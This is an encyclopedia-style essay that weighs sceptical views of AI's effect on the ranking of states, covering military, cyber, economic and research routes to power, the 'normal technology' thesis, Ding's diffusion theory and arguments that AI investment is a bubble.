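# Scepticism about AI's importance to world power: the "ordinary technology", "bubble" and "not really intelligent" objections, and the charge of moving goalposts

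## What is claimed about AI and the power of states

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as interpreting a photograph, writing a program or playing Go. Since the late 2010s many politicians, company heads and defence analysts have held that AI will determine which states are powerful. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Sceptics think this is badly wrong, though for different reasons. Some regard AI as a technology like electricity, important but ordinary. Others see a financial bubble, or deny that the machines are intelligent at all. Their opponents reply that such critics demand more each time a machine meets their standard.

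The disputed claim is about AI's effect on the ranking of states by power. If AI made every country a fifth richer and every army a fifth deadlier, the world would change a good deal, but the ranking would stay the same. To change the ranking, AI has to strengthen some states more than others, and the difference has to last long enough to matter.

Three texts make the case at length, and they concern different kinds of AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, kept to narrow AI, meaning systems that do only one task, like the Go program AlphaGo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote about superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*,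 define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Between narrow AI and superintelligence lies artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition but usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Today's frontier models, the most capable at a given time, fit none of these categories well. A single model drafts contracts, writes software and reads images, so it is hardly narrow, but it is not vastly better than people at nearly everything.

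### Four routes from AI to power

Horowitz describes three military uses of AI: steering drones or ships without a person at the controls, sorting information (the Pentagon's Project Maven set out to automate the analysis of drone video), and helping a commander run a battle through layers of algorithms. All three make military operations faster. They may also make the number of machines matter more again. Since the Second World War the leading armed forces have bought fewer, more advanced machines, and swarms of cheap networked ones could make an expensive fleet look like a bad investment. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, would gain from using capital in place of soldiers.

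Aschenbrenner makes a far stronger claim, based on the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Since the coalition had no real advantage in numbers, Aschenbrenner attributes the result to technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He argues that superintelligence would produce a lead of that size quickly, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

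He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This step is important because nuclear weapons are the usual reason for thinking that no lead in other arms can be decisive between great powers.

The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition fought with equipment it had already built and trained on, so the comparison shows the value of a lead in deployed military equipment. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a lead in the laboratory to become a lead in the field within a few years, and he grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. Specialists also disagree about the nuclear step. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*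 (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a debate over whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

Cyber operations need no factories, so they could matter sooner. A model that finds faults in code faster than people do helps attackers, who need only one way in, and defenders, who can fix faults before anyone exploits them. The state with the better model gets to use it first for both purposes. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking good enough to shut down an older military outright, and thinks a lead of only months might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that capable AI hackers could become widely available and make attacks easier for rogue groups. That would weaken states in general without strengthening any one of them.

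Hacking can also wipe out a lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. By his account, the United States could develop the technology first and still have no lead over China.

Economic growth changes the power of states more slowly, but the historical evidence for it is stronger. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) gives figures for the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each held about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China six and India less than two. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. This is one of the clearest historical cases of a technology changing the relative power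 of states, though it took more than a century.

Whether AI can do the same depends on the size of the gain and even more on its distribution. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $13 trillion of economic activity by 2030, or about 16 per cent of cumulative world output. The gain would be uneven, which matters because an even gain would leave the ranking of states unchanged. The accounting firm PwC, which RAND also cites, put China's productivity advantage over Latin America from AI at as much as 9.4 to 1.

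Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible once robots and AI replace labour. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. If AI and robots did the work, chips rather than births would limit the size of a country's workforce, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI chips as a source of economic power.

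Faster research contributes to the other three routes, and it includes the one mechanism without a close historical parallel, AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "intelligence recursion". Suppose one country's AI can take over AI research six months before its rival's can, and progress then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. More generally, if *L* is the lead and *k* the speed-up, the leader is ahead by *kL* of ordinary progress when the rival reaches that point. If AI doesn't speed up research (*k* = 1), the lead stays at six months.

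This is why Aschenbrenner can say that a lead of only months might be decisive. It is also the step most open to doubt, because nobody knows how large *k* would be or how long it would stay large. If the leader's research soon runs short of chips, time for experiments or good ideas, its progress slows first, and the follower closes the gap.

### How long a lead would last

The three texts disagree most about whether anyone could keep a lead. Horowitz describes two possibilities without choosing between them. If the useful military algorithms closely resemble commercial ones, companies will spread them around the world, countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow quickly, and the gap between strong and weak armies may narrow. If the important uses come out of purely military research, or if computing power costs more than most countries can afford, the leaders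 will extend their lead. In either case, training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a copy can be used in places that could not have trained the original.

Horowitz also doubts that invention alone does much to determine which states are powerful. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. On this view, power depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, armies and governments until it changes how they work.

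Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead in AI is worth having and that the United States must lock down its laboratories to keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state dominance over the rest, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated that no superpower would stand by while another turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Both camps believe that a lead could be turned into such an advantage, but they disagree about whether rivals would let any state get that far.

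The claim has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version, Horowitz's, is that AI will benefit the states that adopt it well, as railways and aircraft carriers did. The strong version is that if AI comes to do scientific and military research by itself, and the leading state can stop rivals from copying or sabotaging it for a year or two, that state will dominate the others to a degree that none has since the start of the nuclear age. An objection can refute the strong version without refuting the modest one.

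### Governments that act on the claim

The United States has acted mainly by controlling chip exports. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy, but those companies could still use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because Washington fears that buyers there will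 pass them on.

The government's stated reasons follow the routes above quite closely. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons. It also lists cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption and the theft of algorithms as concerns. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts from the data-centre licence, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

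On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the term was adopted before it had one. The change of name does not imply that anyone has built superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. The chip rule uses the new term throughout but bases its threshold on processing performance, which can be measured. In October Trump also announced a task force on the technology.

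China committed itself earlier, in its 2017 national AI strategy. The strategy, which Horowitz quotes, calls AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aims to "build China's first mover advantage" and lead the world. The state also backs a Beijing institute that aims to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, the institute's director has called AGI a "global strategic high ground".

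Conduct of this kind is good evidence of what governments believe, but it does not show that they believe it firmly, and it is poor evidence that they are right. If falling behind would do a country fifty times as much harm as a policy that prevents it, the policy is worth adopting once the chance that the claim is true exceeds one in fifty. A government could therefore sensibly adopt it while thinking the claim probably wrong. RAND describes all these governments as "betting" on AI, which seems accurate. Governments that act alike have also not judged the claim independently, since each is partly reacting to the others.

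The sources also give motives other than security for the November rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives both a security aim and a commercial one, promoting American technology around the world.

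Governments also misjudge technologies, sometimes by expecting too little of them. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, out of loyalty to the battleship, used it mostly to carry spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies saw that it was a floating airfield. Anyone who judged the future of naval power by British conduct in those years would have wrongly expected the battleship to matter more than the carrier.

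Belief in AI's importance has consequences even if it is mistaken. Chip controls, for example, change who can train a frontier model, and RAND suggests that the willingness to believe in AI's transformative power may prove to be AI's greatest impact.

### Four propositions that the debate runs together

Arguments about whether AI is "overrated" tend to go in circles because the word covers at least four propositions:

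1. Machines can do X, where X is some definite task.
2. Machines are intelligent.
3. AI companies are worth their price.
4. AI changes the ranking of states.

Only the claim about states' rank is about power. Rank depends on what one state gains and another does not. "Machines can do X" is about capability, which is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers often measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. "Machines are intelligent" is partly a claim about what the word means, so no benchmark can settle it alone. The price of companies depends on future profits.

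Sceptics of AI's importance dispute different propositions. Those who call AI a bubble deny that the companies are worth their price. Those who say machines do not really think deny that they are intelligent. People who call AI an ordinary technology deny, or at least heavily qualify, the proposition about rank. They can still grant every capability on the list, because they attribute the delay to diffusion. Critics can apply the word "hype" to any of the four propositions, so its meaning depends on what they think was exaggerated. People who allege that the goalposts have moved are complaining that someone treated a task as proof of intelligence and withdrew the test once a machine had passed it, which does not require denying any of the four.

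Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, shows that a sceptic can accept AI's capability while doubting its intelligence and market value. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is deeply scornful of AGI. Yet he accepts that machines already beat people at many specific tasks, and he sees an important role for AI in national security organisations. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because computers do not "give a damn" and so cannot supply the judgment that command requires. He also thinks the market is probably in the manic phase of a bubble. He rejects the idea that AI will be decisive, but expects it to make war and espionage more complicated.

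Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is a much higher standard than matching people at most intellectual tasks. A machine that falls well short of his standard could still find the submarines.

Other combinations of views are just as coherent. An investor might think AI shares are absurdly overpriced and still expect data centres to make their host country stronger, because the buildings would remain after a crash that ruined shareholders. Or AI companies might justify their valuations by selling the same service to every government, which would leave the ranking of states by power unchanged.

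The propositions are separate, but evidence about one can still bear on another. Lindsay fears that a crash in the price of AI companies could harm global security more than any runaway machine, so for him that price matters to states even though AGI does not. Whether AI is really intelligent bears less directly on state power. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine says strategists assume, without stating it, that computers can reproduce biological intelligence. It discusses an argument by the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop that they cannot, and that AI, however well engineered, will therefore always be prone to stupid and possibly catastrophic mistakes. The essay takes no position on whether Bishop is right. But an army planning around autonomous aircraft needs to know how often they will fail and whether engineers can keep reducing that rate, which are questions about capability rather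 than about the word "intelligent".

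## The view that AI is another general-purpose technology

People who call AI an ordinary technology compare it with electricity, the car and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that many sectors can use them but benefit fully only after reorganising around them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known statement of the view. They describe today's AI as a tool that people control, and predict that AI will transform economies over decades. They recommend that governments treat it like other powerful technologies, by making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and avoid drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence.

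They present all this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

### Why they expect decades

The prediction depends on separating four stages that a technology passes through. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and a limit on speed for each stage.

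| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation: products | An AI code editor | Doing a task reliably is harder than doing it once | Trials of people with and without the product |
| Adoption: people start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning takes time, and errors can be dangerous | Surveys |
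| Diffusion: organisations change how they work | Highly personalised services | Firms must reorganise; laws and norms must change | Economic statistics |

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, he granted that a system could learn to handle unusual cases without a programmer writing rules for each one. But it would often have to learn them inside real organisations, which are slow to let an unreliable system practise. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

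The authors illustrate the gap between a good score and a useful product with a hospital tool. The American health-records company Epic sells software that gives doctors early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening condition that arises from infection. Epic put the software's accuracy at 76 per cent, but in June 2021 Tech Brew (2021) reported that an independent study had found 63 per cent. Accuracy here means the chance that the software ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so a coin toss would score 50 per cent. The researchers, from the University of Michigan, found that the software missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who did not, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model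 to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

When researchers later gave the model only data from before any test or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from records of what doctors did once they suspected sepsis. A second version scores between 82 and 92, yet in a 2026 trial at several hospitals only 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites this result as an example of a good model that still burdens staff.

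The case supports the "ordinary technology" view on reliability, but it is a rather poor example of slow adoption, because hospitals bought a safety-critical product quickly, though the benefit was slow to follow. More than half of American hospitals used the tool, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and they began using it before anyone had published an independent check.

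Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last stage with the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The real gain came when they gave each machine its own motor, because a factory could then spread out over a single storey and arrange its machines in the order of the work. The software company Cutover says this arrangement took thirty years to become standard, and that electricity did not supply 75 per cent of manufacturing power until 1929. Narayanan and Kapoor, following the economic historian Paul David, say measurable productivity gains took about forty years to appear.

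### Ding's theory of national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whose work influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, applies the same reasoning to states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he asks why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his argument that the winner was the country that built the institutions to spread a new technology through its whole economy, and that this was often not the country that pioneered it.

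The mechanism depends mostly on skills. Hundreds of trades can use a general-purpose technology, but each has to adapt it to its own work. A few brilliant inventors cannot do that for them. It takes many ordinary engineers, schools to train them, and shared standards that let methods spread between industries.

Ding illustrates the difference with the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany was ahead in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the day, and in much of the science behind it. The American advantage was in machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from one branch of manufacturing to another. Ding attributes this to technical schools and colleges that trained many mechanical engineers.

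This theory should hold when diffusion is slow enough for a faster adopter to overcome the inventor's head start. Suppose one country invents a technology *h* years before its rival and needs *D* years to spread it through its economy. If the rival cuts that time by a fraction *a*, it finishes first when *aD* is greater than *h*. With a head start of six months and a rival that needs 10 per cent less time, the inventor loses whenever its own diffusion takes more than five years. If diffusion takes the inventor twenty years, the rival finishes eighteen months ahead, but if it takes two years, the inventor finishes first. The speed of diffusion is therefore central to the dispute about rank, because it determines whether being first or being good at adoption matters more.

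Ding's theory implies a long contest between the United States and China over training and adoption. Ding thinks the United States is better placed, because its universities train AI engineers more widely and China has been weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. Either government would gain more from widening its supply of competent engineers than from guarding its newest model. On this view, American chip controls would achieve little by delaying a Chinese frontier model by a few months, but could matter a good deal if they limited how much AI Chinese firms can run for everyday work.

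The historical evidence is limited because there have been so few industrial revolutions. The United States also had a continent-sized market and plentiful raw materials in 1900, and with so few cases nobody can say exactly how much of its economic strength was due to engineers. The theory is also about economic strength, which is only one of the routes from AI to power.

### What "normal" denies

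In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes the line as the most blatant expression of the AI race. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI matters but deny that the race has any such finishing line. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) put AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

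China lost most of its share of world manufacturing because of the industrial revolution, so a technology can be normal in this sense and still ruin a great power's position. The thesis is compatible with Horowitz's modest claim, but it contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a year or two could be decisive.

It contradicts that claim less firmly about attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their calm about cyber and biological risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They also argue that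 rival states can match frontier capabilities within months, which, if true, makes any lead short.

This exception matters a great deal for state power. A military hacking unit is a single organisation, works in secret and needs no change in commercial law. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply fully to economic growth, somewhat less to armies, which also have to retrain and reorganise, and hardly at all to cyber operations. Someone could accept their account of factories and still worry about the first six months after a very good hacking model appears.

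### Whether the comparison with electricity holds

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to redesign the factory that uses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes to Aschenbrenner the argument that highly capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation, remove obstacles to their own deployment and learn on the job. If so, the four stages would remain, but the last two would go much faster.

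Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie outside AI itself, so better AI does not remove them. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain. AI may speed up the search for new drugs while clinical trials still take years.

Each side seems right about a different kind of obstacle. AI can supply the missing work when a firm does not know how to reorganise or cannot find engineers, but it can do much less when the firm needs a regulator's permission or its own staff's consent. Much of the delay in rewiring factories came from a lack of know-how or engineers, though owners also waited for old plant to wear out, so the comparison with electrification may overstate how long AI will take. Governments also differ in how quickly they grant permission, and this could affect which states gain.

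Cotra had a different complaint, that she and Narayanan were asking about different dates. Narayanan was asking when AI would have transformed even the most cautious professions. Cotra wanted to know where the first drastic effects would appear, and thought they might come from AI companies that used their models mainly to build better models, with little visible effect outside the companies. If those first effects were military, their date would matter more for the ranking of states than the date Narayanan was asking about.

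Other critics say Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong precedent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay of May 2026, compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which became widely used within years. The essay also challenges their 2025 example of the systems that recommend posts on social media, which still needed about a million lines of ordinary code, much of it written by hand, however good the underlying model. A year later, some companies were writing very little code by hand. This seriously weakens the case for a limit on the innovation stage, since most of the work of turning a model into a product is programming.

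It does less to weaken the case for a limit on diffusion. The figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in about two months counts people who tried it, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for anyone to have rebuilt their work around it. They concede that instant access has removed one old delay and probably made diffusion slightly faster. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, takes their view further. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk Vinsel gave to historians in November, calls the way people are taking up AI normal to the point of being boring.

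### What would refute the thesis

Some critics suspect that no evidence could count against the thesis, and they can cite *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) in support. Its core thesis is that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it "almost tautological". They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of it. They also decline opponents' requests to describe the world of 2035 or 2045.

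The word "normal" also covers some remarkable futures. Cotra described a world in which human chief executives must let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does. Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", though he said it would take decades. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, reasonably asks what is normal about it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* finds a similar problem in the claim that AI cannot usefully be called more intelligent than people who work with AI, since any improvement in the AI would also count as an improvement in the people using it.

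Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, and even Aschenbrenner allows for frictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the chain takes decades and that better AI cannot shorten it much. This stronger claim is the one that matters for world power, and it could certainly be false. They describe the thesis as nearly a truism, but they draw advice from the strong version, for instance that people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development".

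In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan said what would change his mind. One test was a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights without any setup, and do it well enough that people would want to use it. Another was a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, that developers had produced almost entirely in a laboratory. He would also count it as very strong evidence if AI companies began letting their own systems lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. These are proper tests, although the first depends on how well the assistant works, and people will disagree about that after the deadline.

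None of these tests is about states. One that was would be whether a country with a better model, but no advantage in skills or institutions, pulls decisively ahead of its rivals within about five years. If that happened, both Ding's theory and the strong version of the normal-technology thesis would be wrong. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret. Electricity had no measurable effect on productivity for decades and then changed nearly everything, so a few years of modest growth are compatible with almost every view of AI, including the view that it will be transformative.

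### From "snake oil" to "transformative"

Narayanan and Kapoor were at first better known for debunking. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* was about "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", a label they applied to some products, not to the whole field. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter, which had the same title as the book. They described this as a shift of focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future, not as a change of mind.

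In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is less of a reversal than it may look. The 2025 essay had already placed AI among "transformative" technologies such as electricity, and the guide published later that year predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They now expect the rapid progress that the guide treated only as a possibility. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, which is the central claim, and that resilience is the neglected defence against AI's risks.

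Their treatment of AI that improves itself has changed more. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI could do this, and that they had hardly discussed the possibility because outside bottlenecks would remain. In a footnote they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was including the exception in the thesis itself, telling researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November they put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda, though in their early tests AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

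They have acknowledged some of this. In 2025 they wrote that they had been wrong to dismiss as a cognitive bias the feeling that AI was arriving faster than earlier technologies, and that they should have been more explicit about self-improvement. But the four theses of November set out their current position without marking where it differs from the 2025 essay. Most of the changes are in emphasis, but the change from "even if AI improves itself" to "unless AI improves itself" partly concedes the argument about self-improvement, the mechanism that the strong case for AI's importance to states relies on.

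### Other doubts about the word "normal"

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also dislike talk of superintelligence, but they do not expect AI to follow a familiar course. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes large language models as very good statistical models of human language and groups them with markets and bureaucracies, which also let large numbers of people pool and process information. Farrell and Shalizi call language models "a new force in the world" and complain that stories about all-powerful machines are "not nearly weird enough". They think the outcome will depend on how imperfect technology collides with imperfect institutions, and that nobody can predict it.

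This matters for states because they are largely made up of such institutions. A ministry that uses language models to read, draft and decide may become more capable or merely more confused, and the engineers in Ding's account would not determine which. But Farrell and Shalizi's approach has no timetable, which is the only thing that makes the comparison with electricity testable. They propose to map the effects as they occur, so their theory is even harder to refute than the one it would replace.

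Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes far too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since she believes AI still does not work as advertised. She thinks the word repeats an old story in which technology always advances and everyone has to adjust. To counter that story, she cites the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America.

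Watters is unfair in taking "normal" to mean mundane, a reading Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly rejected. But she is right that their stages mostly concern how fast a society adopts AI rather than whether it should. The November essay treats resistance to self-driving cars as an example of the status quo standing in the way of progress.

A government is less free to refuse AI than a school or a hospital, because its rivals may adopt it anyway. The difference depends on how fast AI spreads. If Ding is right, a state that held back would fall behind over decades and could change its mind after watching what happened elsewhere, but if Aschenbrenner is right, it would have only a year or two to do so.

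## The view that AI is overhyped or a financial bubble

Someone who calls AI overhyped may mean that its promoters make claims that go beyond the evidence, or that it is a bubble, with asset prices or investment well above what later earnings will justify. Hype and bubbles often occur together, but a company can describe its product without exaggeration and still overpay for data centres.

### The case from incentives

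Companies that sell AI raise money on forecasts of what AI will do, and bigger forecasts tend to raise more. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 as both an AI company and a rocket company, predicted it might eventually make $26.5 trillion in AI sales. Landymore (2026) points out in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that this is more than China's gross domestic product. Nobody could have good evidence for such a number, but investors who believed it would have paid more for the shares.

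The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term for several unlike technologies, and that people who predict salvation and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the products can do. The Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* (2025) similarly argues that face recognition on phones and spelling correction have little in common, yet the industry invites people to see them as steps towards "one gigantic, controlling Artificial General Intelligence".

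Appeals to national security can also attract public money. A company that presents its data centres as part of a race with China has a stronger case for subsidies, and officials who accept this argument have a reason to override local objections, which are common. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

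Company leaders therefore have a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to trust their claims less, but the motive alone doesn't show how much less. Makers of vaccines and makers of quack remedies both profit from praising their products, and sceptics who sell books have a motive to exaggerate too. The leaders' record of past predictions is better evidence of how far to trust them.

A share prospectus is a rough test of a company's claims, because American law makes the company liable for misleading investors in one. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company promised an "age of miracles" but also spent about 94 pages on risks and warned that its losses would continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic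 had played down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company. That fits poorly with the theory that talk of catastrophe is good advertising, because Anthropic had never had more shares to sell and so had a strong reason to advertise. However, its lawyers' caution may also explain why it played down the dangers.

If AI is overhyped, that weakens the strong claim about state power more than the modest one. Horowitz's comparison of AI with railways and aircraft carriers could still hold if AI delivered only a tenth of what its sellers promise, but Aschenbrenner's argument would fail because it depends on AI doing a century of military research in less than a decade.

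### Spending, debt and share prices

Four of the largest American technology companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them (Sterling, *Bubble or Boom?*, 2026). Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that the AI boom is a bubble (available in Chinese as Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？*, 2026). He considers AI one of the most transformative technologies of the past century, but argues that investors value AI shares too highly and hold too many of them, while companies build and borrow too much.

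Sharma notes that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, are all major players in AI. By his figures, they make up nearly 40 per cent of the index's value and produced about half of its gain this year. Private spending on data-centre construction rose by about 50 per cent over the past year, while spending on all other American building fell by 5 per cent. Much of the borrowing doesn't appear on balance sheets, and he expects leases and other hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over the next decade.

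He also objects to circular financing, in which a cloud company invests in an AI company that spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can then report higher sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces several such links through company filings. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing, invested $8.0 billion in it between 2023 and 2025. In another arrangement, a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

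Such deals are legal and fairly ordinary. Carmakers, for example, lend money to car buyers. The deals become dangerous when the final customers don't appear, because a single failure then costs the investor, the supplier and the guarantor money at once.

Share prices are harder to judge than debts. The Spectator Australia puts the S&P 500 at 41 times its average earnings over ten years, compared with a long-run median of about 16. The ratio has been higher only once since 1881, during the dot-com bubble of 2000. In March, however, John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics told Fortune (2026) that, judged by valuation, the AI bubble had arguably burst already. He was comparing technology companies' share prices with their current earnings, which have grown so fast that prices look moderate by that measure but extreme against a ten-year average.

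The choice between those measures depends on whether the profits will last. The investment firm GMO (2026) thinks they won't. Investors paid 21 times record earnings in 1929 and 35 times record earnings in March 2000, and both times they were extrapolating from a boom. Accounting is another reason for caution. When a cloud company buys chips, the chipmaker records the whole sale at once but the buyer spreads the cost over several years, so total profits look best while spending is rising.

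Professional investors have become more nervous about an AI bubble. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, 34 per cent named one as the biggest "tail risk" in November, up from 23 per cent in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage, and the figure counts the managers who put that risk first, as EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) explains. Newspapers sometimes mistake it for the share who believe in a bubble. Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that 38 per cent thought companies were spending too much on AI.

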